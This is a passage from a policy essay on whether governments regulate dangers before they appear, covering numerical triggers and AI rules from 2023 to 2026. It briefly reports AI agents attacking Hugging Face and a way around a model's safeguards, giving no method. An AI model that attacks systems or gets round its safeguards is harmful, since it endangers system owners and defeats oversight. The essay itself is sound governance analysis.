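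The 14-day limit on embryo research is closer to a capability threshold. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Around the fourteenth day an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future layout, and after that it can no longer split into twins. The committee wanted a clear limit that scientists couldn't interpret in their own favour. The limit ruled out almost no research that scientists could do at the time, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much longer than a week.

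In May 2016 two teams reported embryos that had survived for 12 or 13 days. They had stopped the experiments because of the 14-day limit, so it worked as intended when it first began to matter. Researchers then pressed for change, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of forbidden practices and suggested case-by-case review after public discussion. Supporters argue that studying the third and fourth weeks could explain many miscarriages and birth defects. Opponents reply that a limit means little if people give it up once they can cross it. The society could change its guidelines by its own vote, but in Britain the limit is law and only Parliament can change it. A capability threshold in a company policy is like the society's guideline, because the company can change it without anyone else's approval.

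The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country is known to have put one there. Both superpowers could already hit each other with missiles from the ground, which were cheaper and easier to control, so they gave up little. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was also narrow. It covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use lasers for aiming. A Chinese company was already offering a portable laser weapon for sale that year, so the ban came after the capability appeared but before the weapon was widely used.

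The people who accepted the four early rules had to give up little. The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted only months, researchers couldn't yet grow embryos for as long as the limit allowed, and the weapons had limited military value. Developers of frontier models would have to give up much more under limits on those models, so these cases are only modest evidence that governments will act early on AI.

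### Why some events lead to treaties

People who study AI governance have proposed five conditions that make a shocking event likely to produce an international agreement:

- an existing institution that can bring countries together and draft a text
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- interests that point the same way
- a solution that is ready to adopt

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole are the usual examples of dangers that led governments to act. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody directly, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened their rules on training and emergency planning, and nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Other governments studied the accident and learned from it without needing a treaty.

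Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, countries adopted two conventions at the IAEA, one on warning neighbours about an accident and one on providing help. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so its staff had a text to start from. It also had Soviet members and experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. But the conventions covered only what was easiest to agree on, and a treaty on reactor safety took until 1994.

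Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Industry resisted limits for years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Agreement |
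|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for domestic use | None |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet confirmed | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Montreal Protocol in 28 months |

The ozone hole is a less clear example of governments acting after a shocking event than its reputation suggests. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before scientists announced firm evidence that CFCs were causing the hole. Negotiators had relied on the broader 1974 theory that CFCs deplete ozone, so they did not need proof of what caused the hole. Interests also shifted during the negotiations, as DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986.

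The response to Fukushima suggests that governments act more strongly when harm crosses borders. The 2011 accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was already in place to respond, but most of the damage stayed in Japan and the resulting action plan had no legal force. The response to Covid-19 is evidence against this, since the pandemic harmed every country and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments still needed more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025, and the United States stayed out.

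Some of the ten cases in the first table also don't fit. Iraq's hidden programme had harmed nobody abroad, but it led to the Additional Protocol. Countries agreed on the Outer Space Treaty and the laser ban without a disaster. An institution, a workable text and compatible interests may therefore help countries reach agreement whether or not a shocking event comes first, and the event seems to affect mainly the timing.

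"Aligned interests" is the least useful condition for making predictions. Like Kingdon's theory, it is too easy to fit to past cases, because analysts usually judge whether countries' interests were aligned by whether they agreed.

An AI incident could easily fail to meet two of the conditions. AI has no close equivalent of the IAEA, an organization with decades of technical work behind it and members on both sides of the main rivalry. The cause could also be hard to establish. Instruments can trace fallout to its source, but if a power grid failed, investigators would have to separate what an AI model did from the decisions of its developer, its user and the grid's operator.

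### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Most lists of such cases start from famous events. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) adds the Morris worm, a program that disabled about a tenth of the early internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team, and the gene-edited babies that a Chinese scientist announced in 2018, after which China made the practice a crime. Lists like these leave out successful early laws, which can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from them.

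Studying only the dangers that led to crises makes governments seem slower to act than they are. Suppose 100 new dangers appear and governments act early on 40 of them. Of the other 60, 30 fade away and 30 cause a crisis that leads to a law. A historian who starts with the crises will find only those 30 laws and conclude that governments always wait for disaster, missing the 40 early actions and the 30 cases where waiting did no harm. The ten cases in the table have this problem and also the opposite one. Four were included because the rule came first, so the six-to-four split doesn't show how often governments act early.

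The choice of dates matters almost as much. Counting the warnings about India from the intelligence reports of January 1972 instead of Denney's memo would cut the delay before the first guidelines from almost twelve years to less than four. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging several satellites. Counting that as a demonstration would move the Outer Space Treaty into the other group. Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Officials in 1964 had many memos to read, and most of the dangers in them never materialised.

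Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the five events compared here cover only a few of them. Three Mile Island lacked cross-border harm, aligned interests and an internationally useful solution, so the case doesn't reveal which absence was decisive. Researchers could do better by starting from warnings instead of disasters. They could take every danger that official scientific advisers raised in, say, 1975, 1985 and 1995, and record whether the government acted, whether the harm occurred, and which came first. That would also show how often a government that ignored a warning turned out to be right.

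## How numerical triggers have worked in practice

A numerical trigger may work well when it becomes law but fail a few years later, because technology improves and companies design products around the number. Governments and international bodies have used such triggers for decades to restrict exports, plan nuclear inspections, close weak banks and release emergency money. The table gives seven examples.

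| Trigger | Number | What it stood for | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports | 7,000 million operations per second (1996) | Usefulness for military work | The president, with a report to Congress |
| US encryption exports | 40-bit keys (1992) | Whether US intelligence could read the messages | The executive branch |
| Missile exports | 500 kg carried 300 km (1987) | Ability to deliver a simple nuclear warhead | Member governments, by consensus |
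| US chip exports to China | Processing score of 4,800 and 600 gigabytes per second (2022) | Usefulness for training AI models | The Commerce Department |
| Nuclear inspections | 8 kg of plutonium, one month | Material for one bomb, and the time to make it | The IAEA, under pressure from members |
| US bank capital | 8% of risk-weighted assets (1992) | Ability to absorb losses | Bank regulators and Congress |
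| Pandemic bonds | 250 deaths, 12 weeks and other conditions (2017) | Severity of an outbreak | Nobody until the bonds matured |

### Computers that outgrew their limit

In the 1990s the US government required licences to export powerful computers, which can help engineers design weapons, submarines and aircraft. It measured their power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes the changing limits. From January 1996, companies could export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. In August 2000 President Clinton replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000. In January 2002 President Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export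 Controls* (2002). The limit for civilian buyers had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

These increases followed what was available on the market. In 2000 officials expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit slightly above that. Restricting a product that anyone can buy achieves little, but a limit chosen this way reflects what a government can control rather than what is dangerous. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress mentioned only 22. The government also didn't know which countries could use such computers for military purposes.

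Even the argument that buyers could get the computers elsewhere was sometimes weak. A Stanford University study helped persuade the government to relax the limits in 1996. But GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that China, Russia and similar countries had no unrestricted source of machines above 2,000 MTOPS outside the United States, and that American exporters had lost no sales to foreign competitors.

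The measure was also failing because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, two and a half times the limit Clinton set the following year. Clusters were harder to run than single machines, but experts in China and India knew how to build them.

GAO called MTOPS outdated in December 2000, but the government didn't replace it until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula barely distinguished cheap clusters from specialised supercomputers of more military value. Those supercomputers were often vector machines, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector machines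 and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and any other machine needed one above 2.5 trillion.

Officials forgot to update some parts of the rules, which kept their old numbers. One passage still had a figure of 500 MTOPS after several increases in the main limit. Another set a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. In 2006, officials converted that limit to the new units instead of removing it.

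Congress had tried to prevent careless increases with a law for the 1998 budget year, which required the president to justify each one in a report discussing foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found both reports from 2000 inadequate, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion about the report on the new formula. The increases took effect anyway, because the law required only a report.

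### Encryption keys

The US government allowed exports of encryption products weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break. An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992, companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰).

In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another in three and a half hours. That month the government began allowing 56-bit keys if companies promised to add a way for officials to recover them. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that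 cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the limits on consumer software.

As computers got faster, a fixed MTOPS limit would have restricted more and more harmless products, whereas the encryption limit allowed products that no longer protected their users from criminals. In January 1996 seven cryptographers recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and about 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. The higher figure allowed for faster computers, because if attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, they can break keys one bit longer each time, or about 13 bits longer after 20 years.

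Companies also looked for ways to sell stronger products without breaking the rules. The international version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency 24 of the bits, so the agency had to find only 40 while everyone else had to find all 64.

The limits couldn't keep encryption software in the United States. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. Because the rules didn't cover printed books, PGP's supporters later published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

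The weak products remained in use after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the short keys of the 1990s, then break those keys with about $100 of rented computing.

### Missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement that seven governments set up in 1987. Its members, now 35, agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is far enough for a strike in a compact region such as the Middle East. The numbers have never changed, because any change needs every member's agreement.

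Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under the thresholds of 300 km and 500 kg. The United States accused China of supplying its M-11 missile to Pakistan. China maintained that the missile's range was below 300 km, but that figure assumed a warhead well over 500 kg, and the missile could fly further with a lighter one. In 1994 China accepted an American definition that covers any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its advertised range. This closed the loophole for missiles rated with heavier warheads but didn't affect missiles that can't quite carry 500 kg for 300 km.

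The numbers work poorly for drones. The Reaper, an American surveillance and attack drone, easily exceeds both, so members were supposed to treat exporting it like exporting a ballistic missile, even though it is slow and reusable. China, which isn't a member, sold armed drones to several countries in the Middle East. The United States proposed milder treatment for slow drones but couldn't get every member to agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would, on its own, apply the milder rules to drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour.

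Iran's Shahed-136 shows the opposite problem. Russia has launched thousands of Shahed-type drones at Ukraine. The Shahed-136 can fly more than 1,000 km but carries only about 50 kg of explosives, a tenth of the regime's 500 kg limit. Iran isn't a member either, so a lower limit wouldn't have stopped it, but anyone using the limit as a measure of danger would have overlooked the drone.

### Chips made for the Chinese market

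In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Developers need fast connections between chips because they train large models on thousands of them at once.

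A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the full computing power of the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar change to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the cheap training run that fell below SB 1047's cost limit.

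The department took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on data exchange and restricted every chip scoring 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. The density limit kept companies from avoiding the rule by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut an A100 in half, each half would have scored only about 2,500, but its density would still have been 6.0, so it would have been restricted.

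Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a milder set of controls began. The chip had less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but could read its memory faster, which often matters more when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, but reversed course that summer. By December 2025 politics and trade mattered more than the score, and President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the 2023 limit.

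### Nuclear quantities and the time to make a bomb

The IAEA derives its inspection targets from lead time. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

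The agency then estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table compares these times with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which determine how often inspectors visit.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
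| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

For these estimates, the agency assumes the worst case, in which the country already has secret facilities, has practised the process with harmless materials, and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. Even so, the first goal allows more time than a country would need to make bomb parts. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about 20 days before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

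The agency also discloses how often its checks may fail. In 2001 it planned its accounting checks to detect a missing significant quantity with a probability of 90% or 20%, depending on the priority, and usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. AI developers seldom give such figures for their capability tests.

The quantities are hard to change because they determine the agency's workload. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium for its own planning. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and its members already underfund it. The uranium figures have not changed since the agency's first glossary in 1980. A bomb needs no less material than it did then, so the numbers have gone out of date much less than the MTOPS limit did, but the 8 kg figure for plutonium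 may have been too high from the start.

Inspectors missed a detection goal in Iran in 2025. They had to stop work when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on July 30 the agency told Iran that the check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

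In November 2026, seventeen months after the bombing began, the agency still couldn't verify where the uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Its board did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council until that September, The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. The one-month goal made the problem clear within weeks but couldn't get inspectors back in.

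The wars make it harder to draw a lesson from this case. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes, so they didn't lose track of the uranium through neglect. The strikes began the day after the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Countries may be less willing to admit inspectors if they fear that an attack will follow a finding against them.

### Bank capital

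American bank supervisors must act when a bank's capital falls below a set level. Capital is roughly what would be left for the bank's owners after it had paid its debts, so it absorbs losses. Congress imposed this requirement, called "prompt corrective action," in 1991, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed in the 1980s and critics had blamed supervisors for seeing problems and doing too little.

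GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes the rules as they stood during the financial crisis. A bank was undercapitalised if its total capital fell below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or if its core capital fell below 4% of either its risk-weighted or its total assets. It then had to submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible capital fell to 2% of total assets, supervisors generally had to close the bank within 90 days.

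Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below one of the capital thresholds. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first triggering the rules. At the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were still open, had adequate capital and were not on the official list of problem banks. Most of the others that hadn't failed were still in trouble.

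The main reason was that reported capital falls late. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital, or 6%, and borrowers stop repaying loans worth $10 million. Its reported capital may hardly change until the bank admits that it won't get the money back. If it then writes off $5 million, it has $1 million in capital and $95 million in assets, or about 1.1%. It has dropped from the healthiest category to the worst in a single report. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rules had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

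GAO reported in 1991, the year the law passed, that capital was typically a lagging indicator in the bank cases it reviewed, so Congress could have known this. GAO also judged that supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases.

Supervisors also had earlier warnings during the crisis. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. In GAO's statistical analysis, bad loans and a shortage of ready cash helped predict failure. Supervisors had to act when capital ratios fell too low, but that came too late. They could choose how to respond to the earlier signs, and in many cases they did nothing or acted only in the final days.

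Some banks probably raised capital to avoid reaching the trigger, and they don't appear among the 569, so the losses don't prove that the trigger was useless. Losses as a share of assets were similar whether or not a failed bank had triggered the rules, but the comparison is rough because the banks that failed without triggering them were generally larger. The Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision accepted that the rules hadn't prevented losses but said they ensured hopeless banks closed promptly, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*.

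GAO recommended considering additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. An earlier trigger would also catch more banks that would have survived. At the end of 2009, 702 banks were on the official problem list, and 157 banks failed in 2010, so at least 545 of the listed banks didn't fail that year. Some may have survived only because supervisors stepped in, so they can't all be counted as false alarms, but the number shows why regulators hesitate to make early warnings binding.

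Regulators later raised some of the capital ratios. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023, although rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds by billions of dollars. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy that had long argued for triggers based on more than capital, partly blamed the collapse on regulators' failure to add such triggers.

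### The pandemic bonds

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 showed how slowly donors send money during an outbreak. In response, the World Bank arranged insurance for the world's poorest countries, partly by selling bonds to investors. Investors earned interest, but would lose some or all of their money to the insured countries if an outbreak met conditions set in advance. Outsiders had to be able to check these conditions, because investors wouldn't have accepted a payout that depended on an official's opinion.

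According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), Covid-19 had to satisfy all of the following:

- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in cases in those countries

For this purpose, the outbreak began on December 31, 2019, so nothing could have been paid before March 24, 2020, however fast the virus spread. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic on March 11. Cases first met the growth condition on March 31, but checking it required two weeks of data, and the independent firm that did the calculation reported the result only in mid-April. On April 27, almost four months after the outbreak began, the World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries,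 an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money reached them by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that when the outbreak met the conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total. Those countries were testing few people, so many cases went unreported, and the payment may have come later in the outbreak than this figure suggests. The donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and did reasonably well financially. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the scheme. But countries could spend the payout only on responding to an outbreak, whereas they might have used earlier money to prepare for one.

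The conditions had already prevented a payment for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because too few people died in any second country. A separate World Bank cash fund, which needed only a committee's approval, sent $50 million. This fund was faster and covered an emergency that the numerical conditions excluded, but it depended on the donors agreeing and having money left. The World Bank didn't renew the insurance after July 2020.

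### Four recurring faults

| Fault | Examples | Designs that reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| The number drifts away from the danger | MTOPS, 40-bit keys | Allowing for progress in advance, or measuring something that changes slowly |
| Companies build products just under the line | A800, H20, export Iskander | Counting inherent ability, or adding alternative conditions |
| The indicator lags | Bank capital, counts of deaths | Working back from lead time, or adding earlier indicators |
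| Nobody has to obey the alarm | Bank watch lists, Iran's uranium, reports to Congress | Compulsory action by a deadline |

Whether a trigger requires all of its conditions or just one affects two of these faults. If it requires all of them, a company can avoid it by changing one feature, as Nvidia did in 2022, and the alarm is delayed until the slowest measurement is in, as happened with the pandemic bonds. If any one condition is enough, as in the bank rules, the trigger is harder to avoid and the alarm comes sooner, but false alarms are more common. If four independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), and the chance that all four do is less than one in 100,000.

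Publishing a threshold helps companies build just under it, but keeping it secret makes it harder for them to work out their duties. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that export rules got the balance about right by making thresholds public and keeping assessment methods classified, unlike the secret framework that the US government drew up for frontier models in 2026. Companies could work out their duties without learning exactly how officials judged the danger. Frequent revisions make thresholds harder to game, but only if officials move nearly as fast as the companies. Nvidia got around the 2022 rule in about a month, and the government took twelve months to close the gap.

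Compulsory action works best when one authority has both the information and the power to act. American supervisors can close a bank, while the IAEA can only report to its board and the Security Council. Compulsory action also needs a number that people trust, because a false alarm would force harmful action. This may be why Congress tied it to capital, which banks already reported every quarter, rather than to an earlier sign of trouble that was easier to dispute.

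### What carries over to AI

The IAEA's method of starting from lead time could be useful for AI. A regulator could estimate how long an attacker who had already prepared everything else would need to turn a model's new ability into a working attack, then require tests often enough to leave time for a response. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly tied the interval between tests to a safety margin. The regulator could also state how often its tests would miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

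However, the nuclear system depends on properties that AI models lack. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and if a country removes 8 kg, the stock is 8 kg short. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. There is also no agreed unit of dangerous ability, and a model's abilities can grow after a test. Compute thresholds avoid some of these measurement problems, but they go out of date much as MTOPS thresholds did.

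Governments also have more trouble correcting a late or badly placed threshold for AI. When the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, it could stop further shipments but not recover the A800s already in China. A cluster of chips is large and expensive, and its owner can't duplicate it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them as freely as they copied PGP, and a later, stricter rule won't remove the copies. A trigger for publishing weights therefore has to work before release, when testers know least about what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

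## What governments did about AI before and after dangerous capabilities appeared

Governments began writing rules for frontier models in 2023, and by the end of 2026 AI agents had broken into real computer systems. This section uses those three years to test three claims: that governments act only after a dangerous capability has been demonstrated, that a demonstration is enough to make them act, and that they respond only to the danger they have just seen.

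| Date | Demonstration or warning | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | President Biden orders developers to report on very large training runs (revoked January 2025) |
| August 2024 | – | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | – | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| May–July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI can't rule out that new models would help novices make weapons | The US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
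| September–December 2025 | – | Governors sign California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – |
| June 2, 2026 | – | President Trump signs an order on testing models (EO 14409) |
| June 4, 2026 | – | Two members of Congress release a draft AI bill |
| June 12, 2026 | Officials have heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until June 30 |
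| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses an attack on Hugging Face by its agents | Members of Congress introduce two bills on July 23 |
| August 3, 2026 | – | The White House confirms that it has finished its testing framework |
| September 12, 2026 | Heads of leading developers call for slower progress | Trump dismisses the calls on September 14 |

### Rules that came before an incident

The EU's AI Act is the clearest evidence that governments don't always wait for a dangerous capability to appear. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force nearly two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a new capability influenced that part of the law. But ChatGPT had shown that AI was useful and popular, not that it could help someone make a weapon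 or break into a network.

California is harder to classify. Before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with extra safeguards because, after testing, they couldn't rule out that it would help novices make weapons. In June, an expert group that Newsom had appointed wrote that the evidence for such risks had grown since its draft report in March. The tests hadn't established that the models were dangerous, and nobody had been hurt, so whether California waited for a demonstration depends on whether these test results count as one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists Illinois, along with California and New York, as a state with a frontier safety law.

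Congress has passed no such law, but it left the states free to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months earlier, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. That law fits the claim that legislators wait for harm, since deepfakes already had many victims.

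### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California could have adopted a stronger law a year earlier. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose violations caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

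Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing, but he agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

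OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, as had several Democratic members of Congress from California. After the legislature adopted some of the amendments Anthropic wanted, the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

It is hard to tell how much Newsom's stated reasons for the veto mattered. His objection to regulating by size was reasonable, as DeepSeek's cheap training run showed a few months later, but SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also identifies developers by the size of their training runs. SB 53 differs mainly in requiring much less of them. It relies mostly on published plans and incident reports, and doesn't require a shutdown ability or an outside audit.

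A year of growing evidence was followed by a milder law, which suggests that a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle. But the expert group had recommended transparency partly because it would produce more evidence, so Newsom could fairly say that he was following its advice. Either way, the early AI laws, like the early rules on embryos and orbital weapons, required the people they restricted to give up little.

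### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

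Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could then repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials.

This danger became visible without an attack. The result was also easier to believe than a test score, because the flaws were in real software and its maintainers had to fix them. Anthropic had commercial reasons to advertise its model's abilities, but the maintainers had patched all three flaws described above by the time of the announcement.

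### The order of June 2

Eight weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Until then, his administration had opposed most AI regulation, and in December 2025 it had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

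*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, determines which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and nothing in the section of the order that creates it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

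This order contains a capability threshold, whereas Biden's relied on computation. But the threshold is secret, and a developer whose model crosses it has no duty to do anything. The order therefore falls short of an if-then commitment, in which both the condition and the response are supposed to be firm.

The order is firmer about defence, directing agencies to strengthen government networks and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

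Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a version that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day review period, and an early unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. Koonin attributes the retreat to Trump's fear of hindering American leadership. Mythos probably led the president to consider model testing, but it didn't determine how strict the testing would be.

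The order fits the claim that governments respond only to the danger they have just seen. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) points out that the order covers only cybersecurity, though similar arrangements could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026 developers had been applying extra safeguards against AI advice on such weapons for a year, but no public demonstration of that danger had been as striking as Mythos's hacking.

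The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, praised the order. Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI wanted the government to go further and make testing of the most powerful models mandatory. The article also notes that mandatory testing would favour large, rich companies over their cheaper rivals.

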